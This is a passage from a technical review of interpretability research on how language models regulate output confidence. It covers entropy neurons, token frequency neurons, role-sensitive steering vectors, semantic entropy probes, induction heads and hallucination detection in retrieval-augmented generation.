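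GPT-2 Medium became overconfident once its entropy neurons stopped working. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 nats in the original model to 2.53 without LayerNorm, and the expected calibration error of its token predictions rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. The result is less clear for GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family. Its entropy was 2.40 nats in the original, 2.38 without LayerNorm and 2.36 in the control, so the extra training alone reduced entropy by more. Baroni and colleagues also report that ablating the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 XL moved confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. They describe this as a rise in confidence, but the fall in entropy in GPT-2 Medium is also a rise in confidence, so it is hard to tell which way the XL result went. A reversal would not be surprising, because the sign of the effect depends on what the residual stream already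 contains.

Even in the smaller models, the loss of entropy neurons does not fully explain what changed when LayerNorm was removed. Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three entropy neurons in the GPT-2 Small control to test whether it would behave like the version without LayerNorm. The entropies matched, at about 2.79 nats, but the losses still differed by about 0.06, or 2%. They conclude that the overconfidence of the models without LayerNorm has more complex causes than the loss of these three neurons. Stolfo and colleagues also expect that other components help regulate output confidence, and they identified one such kind, which acts directly on the logits.

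## Other neurons that change output confidence

An entropy neuron changes all the logits by nearly the same factor. A model can also lower its output confidence by moving its prediction towards tokens that are common in the training text. If the context doesn't help predict the next token, the best guess is the *unigram distribution*, in which each token's probability is its overall frequency in that text. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that move the output towards or away from this distribution and called them token frequency neurons.

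### Token frequency neurons

They worked mainly with Pythia 410M, because researchers could obtain its training text and count the tokens. To measure how far a prediction is from the token frequencies they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{freq}}\,\|\,P_{\text{model}}) = \sum_t P_{\text{freq}}(t)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{freq}}(t)}{P_{\text{model}}(t)}$$

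Across 10,000 tokens, predictions with higher entropy tended to be closer to the token frequencies. A near-certain prediction is far from any broad distribution, so this correlation alone doesn't show that any neuron uses the frequencies.

The next step turns the frequencies into a direction. The centred log-frequency vector has one entry per token:

$$v_t = \ln P_{\text{freq}}(t) - \operatorname{mean}_s \ln P_{\text{freq}}(s)$$

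Common tokens have positive entries in $v$ and rare tokens have negative ones. Adding $\eta v$ to the logits multiplies each token's probability by its frequency to the power $\eta$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If all logits are equal, adding $v$ once gives the unigram distribution.

Stolfo and colleagues then mean-ablated each last-layer neuron. Let $l$ be the logits before the ablation of neuron $i$ and $l^{-i}$ the logits after it. The ablation may change how far the logits lean towards common tokens, so a correction restores their original component along $v$:

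$$\tilde{l}^{-i} = l^{-i} + \frac{(l - l^{-i})\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

The total effect is the same as in the test of entropy neurons. The direct effect uses $\tilde{l}^{-i}$ instead of $l^{-i}$, so "direct" here means only that the effect bypasses the frequency direction. The share of a neuron's effect that depends on token frequency is again $1 - \text{DE}/\text{TE}$. It is 1 if the neuron moves the logits only along $v$, and 0 if it moves them only at right angles to $v$. An entropy neuron that shrinks all the logits also shrinks their component along $v$, so a neuron can have a high share without writing along $v$.

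In Pythia 410M, several last-layer neurons had a substantial share, and ablating them changed the KL divergence about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, the highest shares were around 0.6. The entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small affected the KL divergence much more than its token frequency neurons did, so token frequency neurons may matter less in that model. Some neurons in both models had negative shares, meaning that ablating them changed the loss more when the frequency component stayed fixed. The effect of these neurons through token frequency partly cancels their other effects.

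### A neuron with the wrong sign

Neuron 23.417 (number 417 in layer 23, the last layer of Pythia 410M) raises entropy and brings the model's output closer to the token frequencies, even though it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. It has this effect on tokens because the neuron's own output points against $v$.

The sign makes sense once the current prediction comes into the calculation. For a small step $\eta$ along $v$, the KL divergence changes at the rate

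$$\frac{d}{d\eta} D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{model}}}[v] - \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{freq}}}[v] .$$

If the model favors tokens that are more common than a random token from the training text, this rate is positive, and a step *against* $v$ brings the prediction closer to the token frequencies.

The example vocabulary contains "the", "den" and "form", with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows how two predictions change when a neuron subtracts $0.5v$ from the logits.

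| Model favours | Probabilities before | Probabilities after | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.85, 0.11, 0.05 | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.31 → 0.18 |
| "form" | 0.08, 0.02, 0.90 | 0.03, 0.01, 0.95 | 0.38 → 0.22 | 1.80 → 2.45 |

Stolfo and colleagues infer from the sign that the model favours common tokens, on average, more than their frequency justifies. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because their plot for this neuron covers only tokens that the model predicted correctly, and many of those are probably easy, common words. A model with no overall bias could still have such a neuron if the neuron varies mostly where a common word is likely to come next.

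The neuron's behaviour on repeated text also suggests that its effect depends on the prediction. When a 100-token passage appeared twice in a row, neuron 417 became more active during the second copy. Limiting its activation to the mean *raised* entropy there, so the neuron was now sharpening the output. This may be because a model that is copying a passage often gives a high probability to a specific, less common word, and suppressing common tokens raises that probability further, as in the second row of the table.

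*Emergent Specialization* (2025) selects neurons in the last layer by how ablating them changes the loss on rare tokens. It reports that a small group of these neurons forms during the training of Pythia models, and that some boost rare tokens while others suppress them. Its successor, *Distributed Specialization* (2025), uses the same kind of ablation but excludes the very rarest tokens because they behave inconsistently.

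### One direction for token frequency

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, argue that the neurons are secondary and that the important object is a direction in the residual stream. They fitted one vector $d$ per model so that $W_U d$ matched the log frequencies of tokens as closely as possible. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, this single direction explained 75 to 92% of the variance in log frequency. The final normalized vector then splits into $\lambda d$ and a remainder at right angles to it, so the prediction becomes

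$$P_{\text{model}}(t) \propto P_{\text{freq}}(t)^{\lambda}\, L(t),$$

where $L(t)$ comes from the remainder. At $\lambda = 1$ the token frequencies enter at full strength, and at $\lambda = 0$ they drop out.

On Wikipedia passages, $\lambda$ fell as the model read more text. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens, and jumped back up when they spliced in a different article halfway through. So $\lambda$ tracks how informative the context is rather than its length. In Llama-3.1-70B it even fell slightly below zero, so the model was suppressing common tokens, as neuron 23.417 does.

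On this account, a token frequency neuron is one of many components that can change $\lambda$, along with attention heads and steering vectors. This seems right. Liu and colleagues also state that raising $\lambda$ pulls the prediction towards the token frequencies and lowering it pushes the prediction away from them. That held on average in their test on Llama-3.2-3B, but neuron 23.417 and the formula for the KL divergence both show that it cannot hold for every prediction.

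Changing $\lambda$ can also change the top token. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered a problem about sharing cookies incorrectly after it continued "There are 4 friends" with a comma and did not count the host. With $\lambda$ at 65% of its usual value, "invited" became more likely than the comma, and the model reached the right answer. Its accuracy on 1,536 school maths problems rose from 87.7% to 89.4%. The gain may not generalize, because only two of nine models improved significantly and Liu and colleagues chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results.

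### Role-sensitive neurons

Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Sensitive Neurons*, studied what changes inside a model when it is told that it is an expert, which makes it answer more decisively. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and added a fifth option, "I am not sure". Llama3-8B chose this option for 44.8% of the questions when told it was a non-expert, and for 6.9% when told it was an expert. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was similar, at 69% and 67% respectively.

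To find the neurons, they kept only the questions on which the two prompts led to different choices. For each layer $\ell$ they recorded the residual vector $h^{(\ell)}$ at the last prompt token and averaged the difference over the $N$ remaining questions:

$$\Delta\mu^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(h^{(\ell)}_{\text{expert}}(x_j) - h^{(\ell)}_{\text{non-expert}}(x_j)\right)$$

They then kept the 0.5% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. They intervened only in the middle layers (11 to 19 in Llama3-8B, and similar ranges in Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B), because the expert and non-expert vectors differed most there. These "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons with their own input and output weights. In Llama3-8B, 0.5% of 4,096 coordinates is about 20 per layer. The intervention is therefore activation steering with a very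 sparse vector.

Adding four times this vector to Llama3-8B under the non-expert prompt almost eliminated abstention, and subtracting three times the vector increased it.

| Intervention, non-expert prompt | "I am not sure" | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 38.7% |
| Random sparse vector | 43.4% | 39.7% |
| Role-sensitive vector, ×4 | 3.7% | 63.2% |
| Role-sensitive vector, ×−3 | 65.1% | 25.0% |

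Abstention fell by 41 percentage points and accuracy rose by 25, so the model seems to have got roughly 60% of the newly answered questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It evidently had useful information on many questions it had declined to answer.

On questions without the "not sure" option, adding the vector raised the probability of the top answer in all three models, so it does more than turn the model away from that option. When Huang and colleagues asked for a written rating of "reasoning willingness" from 0 to 9, adding the vector raised the average from 4.9 to 7.6. However, the model gave this rating before answering, so it is not a rating of how likely a particular answer is to be correct.

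It is less clear that these coordinates form a dedicated confidence mechanism. Steering with the full difference vector, which includes the other 99.5% of coordinates, reduced abstention further, to 0.1%, at about the same accuracy. A few coordinates are therefore enough to change the behaviour, but the rest contribute too. Setting the selected coordinates to zero lowered abstention under both prompts, from 44.8% to 23.3% for the non-expert and from 6.9% to 4.0% for the expert. If high values simply meant confidence, zeroing them under the expert prompt should have increased abstention.

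The evidence from free-form text is also mixed. In Llama3-8B's solutions to 300 maths problems, positive steering increased assertive phrases such as "therefore" from 334 to 427, but it also increased hedges such as "maybe" from 13 to 22. Huang and colleagues count this as greater confidence because their score is a ratio in which the assertive phrases dominate.

In Mistral-7B without a role prompt, adding the vector sharply lowered the entropy of the answers, but the model's score on a harder version of MMLU fell from 31.7% to 28.3%, and its score on FACTOR, a test of factual consistency, fell from 67.0% to 62.0%. Huang and colleagues call this "unwarranted certainty" and attribute it to missing knowledge, though they did not separately measure what Mistral knew. Llama3-8B's FACTOR score also fell, from 71.6% to 68.3%, while Qwen3-8B's rose slightly.

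### Semantic entropy neurons

All the measures so far, apart from the written ratings, concern the probabilities of tokens or answer options. Semantic entropy leaves out uncertainty about wording by measuring the spread over meanings. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, computed it by sampling ten answers to a question and grouping those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if a separate language model judges that each implies the other. With $q_k$ as the fraction of answers in group $k$, semantic entropy is

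$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k .$$

Suppose a model answers the question about the hare's nest with "A form" four times, "Form" three times and "It's called a form" three times. The entropy over wordings is 1.09 nats, but the semantic entropy is zero because all ten answers mean the same thing. If it instead gives "form" five times, "burrow" three times and "den" twice, the semantic entropy is 1.03 nats.

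Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from a single residual vector whether semantic entropy would be high or low. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95 and worked best in the middle and later layers. They did nearly as well at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although the probe had not been trained on examples with such passages.

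Han, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Neurons*, tested how much of the vector such a probe needs. They trained probes with L1 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and pushes most weights to exactly zero. The few coordinates with nonzero weights, called semantic entropy neurons, predicted semantic entropy as well as the full vector did, and intervening on them changed the semantic uncertainty of the model's answers. They are named for what they predict, not for how they affect the output. L1 regularization also tends to keep only one of several coordinates that carry similar information, so other sets of coordinates may work too.

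### How the kinds compare

| Kind | Layer | Route to the logits | Effect on token ranking | Can later tokens read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy neurons | Last | Mostly the LayerNorm scale; partly direct in some models | Very small | Only through the chosen token |
| Token frequency neurons | Last | Direct, along the log-frequency direction | Moves common tokens up or down against rare ones | Only through the chosen token |
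| Role-sensitive neurons | Middle | Through all the later layers | Can replace "not sure" with an answer | Yes |
| Semantic entropy neurons | Probes work best in middle and later layers | Through any layers that follow | Depends on how the spread of meanings changes | Yes, if attention layers follow |

The last column depends on attention, since a neuron in the last layer writes its output after the last attention step. Huang and colleagues' maths experiment fits the entry for role-sensitive neurons. They steered only at the last prompt token, yet the wording of the solutions changed. Attention may have carried the altered vector to later tokens, though a different first word could also explain some of the change.

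The four kinds may also overlap. A change in the middle layers could alter output confidence by activating entropy neurons or token frequency neurons in later layers. Steering with the LayerNorm scale held fixed would show how much of the role-sensitive effect depends on that scale.

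## What switches entropy neurons on

Repetition is the best-understood trigger for entropy neurons. When a model continues a passage that already appeared in its prompt, its next-token distribution becomes very concentrated. Some entropy neurons then become more active and partly flatten the distribution.

### Induction heads

Names, phrases and whole sentences often recur in a text, and what followed them the first time is likely to follow them again. Transformers exploit this through *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that came after it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where induction heads promote the continuation "sat on the mat".

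An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, which copies information from each token into the next position. The position of the first "sat" therefore also holds the information that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the induction head uses this information to attend to that position and raise the logit of "sat".

This procedure works for any tokens, even random sequences that occur nowhere in the training text. Researchers therefore identify induction heads by writing a random sequence of $L$ tokens twice and measuring how much attention each head gives to the right earlier position. Kuleshova and colleagues write the score as

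$$\text{InductionScore} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\alpha_{L+j,\,j+1}$$

where $\alpha_{t,k}$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $k$. The $j$-th token of the second copy sits at position $L+j$, and the token that followed it the first time sits at $j+1$. A head that always attends there scores 1.

### The same 100 tokens twice

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 sequences (500 according to an appendix), each consisting of 100 tokens of web text written twice in a row. Both the loss and the entropy fell sharply in the second copy. The average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially, and entropy neurons changed more than any other neurons in the last layer.

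To see what the extra activity did, the researchers *clipped* one neuron at a time. Whenever its activation in the second copy exceeded its mean from the first copy, they reset it to that mean. Clipping neuron 11.2378 (number 2378 in layer 11, the last layer) reduced the entropy of the model's output during the second copy by up to 70%.

The 70% figure is a maximum, and it is relative to an entropy that was already low. The effect is far smaller on ordinary text. Baroni and colleagues measured a drop of just over 3% for three neurons together in GPT-2 Medium. Stolfo and colleagues also tested 1,000 web texts in which a sequence of six tokens happened to recur. Neuron 11.2378 again had the largest effect, but clipping it reduced entropy by at most 20%.

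Some of the other entropy neurons behave differently. Clipping neurons 584 and 2123 slightly raised entropy, so their extra activity was sharpening the distribution. This can happen when a neuron's output cancels part of the existing residual vector. Neuron 2870 flattens the distribution but is strongly active only during the first few tokens of a repeat. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that this is when copying is riskiest. For example, after "Mr. Smith", a second "Mr." may introduce someone else, while a match that has lasted fifty tokens will probably continue.

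### From the attention head to the neuron

A neuron can become active during repetition without depending on induction heads, so Stolfo and colleagues disabled the heads to test for this dependence. They forced the three heads with the highest induction scores, L5H1 (layer 5, head 1), L5H5 and L6H9, to attend to the first token of the text, as inactive heads usually do. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) also ranks L5H1 as the strongest induction head in GPT-2 Small.

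Disabling L5H1 reduced the mean activation of neuron 11.2378 in the second copy from about 9 to about 4. Disabling either of the other two heads alone made little difference, but disabling all three brought the neuron's activation close to its level in the first copy. Disabling random heads from the same layers, selected to be often idle too but with low induction scores, had little effect.

L5H1 could influence the neuron by signalling which token it is copying, or only that it is copying. To distinguish these possibilities, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the head's output at each position with its average output over the second copy. The average contains nothing about the particular token, yet the neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8. Most of the head's influence on the neuron is therefore a general signal that the text is repeating.

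That signal is not enough by itself. When Stolfo and colleagues inserted the same average output in the first copy, where nothing repeats, the entropy neurons hardly responded. They speculate that later components combine the signal with the output of other heads that detect duplicate tokens. The direct contributions are consistent with such an indirect route. L11H8, an attention head in the last layer, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 write strongly into the directions that activate most of the entropy neurons, while the induction heads' own direct contribution often lowers their activation. The exception is neuron 2870, which receives a strong direct contribution from induction heads. The full path from L5H1 to neuron 11.2378 remains unknown.

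Things other than repetition can also switch on entropy neurons. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) recorded GPT-2 Small's last-layer neurons on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The paper does not discuss entropy neurons, but four of the neurons it analyzes have the same index numbers as entropy neurons. Neuron 2123 was strongly active on 11.3% of tokens, mostly word fragments, and was inhibited by complete content words. Neurons 584 and 2378 were active on about 6% of tokens, nearly always together.

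Balogh interprets neuron 2123 as part of a group that resets the prediction towards common function words such as "the" and "in". This interpretation relies on the tokens that the neurons' output vectors promote, which are a poor guide for a vector that lies mostly in the effective null space. The neurons' activations don't have this problem, and they suggest that some of the neurons respond where the next token is hard to predict, whether or not the text repeats.

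### Hedging

One component can make a model confident and another can then reduce that confidence, which Stolfo and colleagues explain as *hedging*. They clipped neuron 11.2378 on ordinary web text and compared the loss on each token with and without clipping. The neuron slightly increased the loss where the model's prediction was right, and prevented much larger losses where the model had confidently predicted the wrong token. In one text, the model predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes", as in "Mesotherapy", but the text continued differently. The neuron was active there and reduced the spike in the loss.

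The trade is favourable because the loss is logarithmic. Suppose a model gives 99% of its probability to a copied token and 1% to a single alternative, and an entropy neuron then multiplies the logits by 0.8.

| | Probability of the copied token | Loss if the copy is right | Loss if the copy is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | 0.990 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| With the neuron | 0.975 | 0.025 | 3.70 |

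Flattening raises the loss by 0.015 nats when the copy is right and lowers it by 0.90 nats when the copy is wrong, so it lowers the average loss if copies fail more than about 1.6% of the time. The neuron is therefore useful if the earlier layers assign slightly too much probability to the copied token, which is plausible for natural text, where repeats are often only partial.

In the main experiment, however, the second copy was exact, so copying always gave the right token. Flattening the output distribution while the model was copying could only increase the loss, yet neuron 11.2378 was very active. This suggests that the neuron lowers confidence in copied predictions in general and does not detect which ones will be wrong.

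Stolfo and colleagues found the same pattern of losses when they clipped the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B. Entropy fell, and the loss fell on correct predictions and rose on incorrect ones.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes another part of GPT-2 Small that counteracts copying. Attention head L10H7, in layer 10, suppresses a token if earlier layers already predict it and it appears earlier in the text. This also improves the model's calibration. But the head lowers the logit of one particular token and can change which token ranks first, while neuron 11.2378 shrinks all the logits together.

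### Copying from a retrieved document

Kuleshova and colleagues looked for the same link in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search system finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. A good answer often copies words from one of these documents, and induction heads do this kind of copying.

SinkRate measures how active an induction head is while a model writes an answer. Idle heads tend to concentrate their attention on a single uninformative token, such as a punctuation mark. SinkRate therefore finds the position that gets the most attention from the answer's tokens and averages that attention. A high SinkRate means the head is idle, and a low one suggests it is copying.

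The main experiments used CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. Kuleshova and colleagues selected the correct answers with the lowest SinkRates and mean-ablated the five strongest induction heads. This raised both the loss and the entropy more than ablating five random heads did, so the induction heads had been supporting the answer and making the model more confident in it.

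The same ablation also made entropy neurons less active in all three models tested, while ablating random heads had almost no effect on them. Ablating the 30 last-layer neurons with the lowest LogitVar then lowered the entropy of the answers. Induction heads thus concentrate probability on the copied token, but they also activate neurons that spread some of it out again. The concentrating effect is stronger, since ablating the heads raised entropy overall.

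This could make entropy a misleading error signal. Developers often treat high entropy as a sign of possible hallucination, which in RAG usually means a claim that the documents do not support. When a model copies the right answer from a correct document, the copying itself causes entropy neurons to increase the entropy. When the model ignores the document and invents an answer, its induction heads are less active, so this increase is smaller. This reduces the difference in entropy between correct and invented answers.

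Kuleshova and colleagues correct for this by multiplying entropy by SinkRate, a method they call INTRYGUE. When the induction heads are active, SinkRate is low, which lowers the uncertainty score. The table shows the AUROC of entropy for separating hallucinated from supported answers, before and after this correction. They used the maximum token entropy and the lowest SinkRate for MS MARCO, which has long answers, and the average of each for CoQA, which has short ones.

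| Model | MS MARCO, entropy alone | MS MARCO, corrected | CoQA, entropy alone | CoQA, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The correction clearly helps on MS MARCO. It does much less on CoQA, the dataset the researchers used to establish the causal link between induction heads and entropy neurons. They point out that CoQA answers are often a bare "yes" or "no", which a model cannot simply copy. The correction can do harm on such answers, raising the false alarm rate from 31% to 43% in Llama-3.1-8B.

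SinkRate is also informative on its own, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.73 in four settings. INTRYGUE could therefore work because it adds a measure of how much a model uses its documents, even if entropy neurons contribute little to the false alarms. A direct test would be to ablate the entropy neurons and check whether entropy then separates good answers from bad ones better. Kuleshova and colleagues measured how this ablation changes entropy, but not how it changes error detection.

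*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five conditions for a sensible uncertainty score. For example, uncertainty should fall if a retrieved document supports the answer the model would have given anyway, and rise if the document contradicts that answer but the model sticks to it. Existing scores satisfied only two of the five conditions. Some compare only the wording or meaning of several sampled answers and do not use token probabilities, so extra entropy from last-layer neurons explains at most part of the failure.

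### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

If entropy neurons weaken copying, ablating them might make a model more likely to repeat a false statement from its prompt. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They sorted the answers into those from the context ("Italy"), those from memory ("France") and those from neither. They then mean-ablated the entropy neurons and recorded which answers changed group.

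The result is a transition score, the percentage of answers in one group that move to another. As a control, the researchers repeated the ablation with 100 random sets of neurons of the same size. The table gives their average score in brackets.

| Model | Memory to context | Neither to context | All answers that changed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.1% |
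| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) | 0.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. The three largest shifts towards the context, 6.2% in Llama-3-8B, 3.3% in GPT-2 and 2.5% in Phi-1.5, are well above the controls. But these shifts concern answers that had matched neither the context nor the model's answer from memory, and such answers were not always mistakes. When a prompt placed the capital of Harney County in Taiwan, Llama-3-8B answered "Burns", which is the county seat. This counted as matching neither because the model's answer from memory was "Oregon".

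There is much less evidence that ablation makes a model switch from its memory to the context. In Llama-3-8B, ablating entropy neurons caused this switch less often than ablating random neurons, and only Mistral-7B showed a sizeable effect. Ablation in Llama-3-8B also moved 3.1% of the "neither" answers to memory, compared with 0.1% for the controls, so the change was not specific to copying.

These results qualify the claim that entropy neurons do not change the predicted token. Tighidet and colleagues always took the most probable token, so an answer could change only if a different token became the most probable. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which use RMSNorm, rescaling alone cannot reorder the tokens, so the changes must come from the part of the neurons' output that reaches the logits directly. A small direct change to the logits is enough when two tokens are nearly tied.

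The changes are also rare, with at most 1% of all answers changing group, which is compatible with the claim that entropy neurons have very little effect on the ranking. In GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, the entropy neurons changed more answers than about 98 or 99 of the 100 random sets. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, they changed more answers than only 91% and 92.5% of the sets, respectively, which is suggestive at best. Random sets are a fairly weak control, because most neurons may add much shorter vectors to the residual stream than entropy neurons. Sets that add vectors of similar length would be a better comparison.

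The replacement value also matters. When Tighidet and colleagues used each neuron's median activation instead of its mean, the share of changed answers in Llama-3-8B fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, and the entropy neurons exceeded only 84% of the random sets. Setting the neurons to very high activations changed 99.5% of the answers. The neurons' effect on ranking is therefore small only near their normal activations.

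Entropy neurons can affect what a model writes even when the ranking of tokens stays the same, provided the model samples its tokens. In the hedging example, the probability of the alternative to the copied token rises from 1% to 2.5%, so sampling picks it two and a half times as often.

### Copying and truth

When a model repeats a statement from a document in the prompt, its induction heads copy it in the same way whether it is true (a hare's nest is a form) or false (a hare's nest is a burrow). The general signal that activates neuron 11.2378 should therefore be much the same in both cases. Kuleshova and colleagues acknowledge the corresponding limit of INTRYGUE, which assigns low uncertainty to an answer that faithfully copies a false document.

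Entropy neurons need not track truth, because a model is trained to predict how a text continues. If the text repeats a false sentence, the false word is the right prediction. Entropy neurons reduce the loss when the model is wrong about that next word. An estimate of whether an answer is true would have to differ between "form" and "burrow" even when the model copies both equally easily, and no experiment has shown that the activity of entropy neurons differs in this way.

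## Whether entropy neurons can set a stated confidence

When a model answers "form" and rates that answer a few lines later, entropy neurons can act both while it picks the answer and while it picks the rating. Because of the order of a transformer's computations, a last-layer neuron acting while the model picks the answer can't directly influence the rating, whatever the neuron has learned.

### From the answer to the rating

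Let $x_t^{(\ell)}$ be the residual vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, in a model with $L$ layers. The attention heads in layer $\ell$ read the vectors as layer $\ell-1$ left them, so

$$x_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\!\left(x_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, x_t^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

What a neuron in layer $\ell$ writes at the answer can therefore be read at later positions only from layer $\ell+1$ onward. No layer follows layer $L$. Its MLP adds to $x_t^{(L)}$, which only the final normalization and the unembedding matrix use, to predict the next token. Stolfo and colleagues concentrated on the last layer because its neurons cannot interact with other layers.

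The next step of generation receives the sampled token but not the probabilities it was sampled from. The token "form" is the same in the text whether it had a probability of 95% or 40%. If the model rates the two cases differently, the difference must come from something that earlier layers wrote.

Entropy neurons could still affect stated confidence indirectly, by changing which tokens the model samples. Suppose a model rates its confidence at 90 when it answers "form" and 50 when it answers "burrow", and an entropy neuron raises the chance of sampling "burrow" from 10% to 20%. Over many runs, the average rating falls from 86 to 82, although the rating for each answer stays the same. A flatter distribution might also make the model more likely to write "perhaps", which could then lower the rating it gives.

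Entropy neurons can affect a stated confidence by changing the text the model writes before it. They have few chances to do this under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, because they seldom change which token that is. They sometimes can, since Tighidet and colleagues found that ablating these neurons can change whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. They have more chances in a reasoning model that samples its text, because a flatter distribution can change any of the hundreds of tokens before the answer, and the model's later output depends on those tokens.

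Kumaran and colleagues generated the answers in a separate phase, pasted them into the rating prompt and decoded greedily. The answer is then fixed input and the model's own predictions at those positions go unused, so last-layer entropy neurons there cannot affect the rating. Deleting the last-layer MLP at every position before the rating position would leave the rating unchanged. The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to check the answers for hedges such as "maybe", and it found none. Changing activations in earlier layers just after the answer still changed the ratings, so that effect cannot come from last-layer entropy neurons at the answer.

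### Neurons in earlier layers

The argument applies only to neurons in the last layer, but similar neurons exist slightly earlier. GPT-2 Medium has the opposing neuron one layer before the last, and Katz and Belinkov found candidates in each of that model's last six layers. Attention in the layers that follow can carry the output of these earlier neurons to later positions.

Entropy neurons could affect a stated confidence in two ways. Each attention layer normalizes the residual vectors before its heads read them, so if the neurons add a large vector at the answer, everything else the heads can read there would shrink. A head might also read the added direction itself, because it has its own matrices, which need not ignore the effective null space as the unembedding matrix does.

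In Gemma 3 27B, the rating position collects information about confidence from the answer-end position at around layers 30 to 36 of 62, so neurons in the last few layers write too late to affect that information. A neuron in the first half of the network would write early enough, but it would also change the input to dozens of later layers, and there is no reason to expect the ranking of tokens to stay the same. Such a neuron would not be an entropy neuron in the usual sense.

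### Shared causes

An earlier signal could also influence both entropy neurons and stated confidence, making them related without either affecting the other. Output confidence would then predict stated confidence to some extent, but ablating the neurons would not change stated confidence.

Induction heads may influence both entropy neurons and stated confidence. They activate entropy neurons, and because they sit well before the last layer, their output can also reach the position where the model states its rating. Kuleshova and colleagues tracked 15 entropy neurons per model, without asking for ratings, and found that most of them reached higher peak activations in answers where the induction heads were more active.

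Such a shared cause could even move output confidence and stated confidence in opposite directions. When a model copies "form" from a passage in the prompt, the copying activates entropy neurons that flatten the output distribution, which lowers output confidence. But if the passage contains the answer, stated confidence should rise.

Another possibility is that the signal behind the rating also controls the entropy neurons. Kumaran and colleagues note that earlier work had not explored the computation upstream of entropy neurons, and they present their study as filling this gap. Their experiments locate a signal that affects ratings, but they did not record entropy neurons, so whether the signal reaches those neurons is still a guess. Recording the neurons' activations while patching the signal would help to settle this.

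Kumaran and colleagues tested a related idea, that the rating draws on the internal state that produced the answer. The last token before the answer is a colon, and the model computes the logits for the answer's first token from the final residual vector there. Steering, patching and mean-ablating the residual stream at the colon changed the ratings no more than doing so at a control position. The same interventions just after the answer changed the ratings a lot.

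This is good evidence that the rating doesn't depend on the model's state at the colon, but it doesn't exclude an earlier common cause. For example, the model might represent how obscure the subject is at the question's tokens, then use that representation separately at the colon and at the tokens after the answer. Interventions at the colon would not detect this.

### At the rating position

In the main prompt of Kumaran and colleagues, each of the ten confidence classes begins with a different token, so a single next-token distribution determines the rating. When the model is about to write the rating, an entropy neuron in the last layer can flatten or sharpen that distribution by rescaling the logits.

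Suppose the only possible ratings are 90, 70 and 50, with logits of 4, 2 and 0, and an entropy neuron multiplies each logit by 0.8.

| | Original logits | Logits × 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of 90, 70 and 50 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.80, 0.16, 0.03 |
| Rating under greedy decoding | 90 | 90 |
| Average of sampled ratings | 87.0 | 85.4 |
| Standard deviation of sampled ratings | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Logit of 90 minus the mean of the others | 3.0 | 2.4 |

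Under greedy decoding, the model writes 90 in both cases. If every greedy rating stays the same, so do the ECE, Brier score and AUROC of those ratings. Sampled ratings spread out, and in this example their average falls by 1.6 points.

The average doesn't always fall. If the logits are 0, 2 and 4 instead, so that 50 is the most probable rating, the same scaling *raises* the average from 53.0 to 54.6. In general, with $r$ as the rating, $z$ as its logit and $s$ as the scale factor, the average changes at the rate

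$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \operatorname{Cov}(r, z),$$

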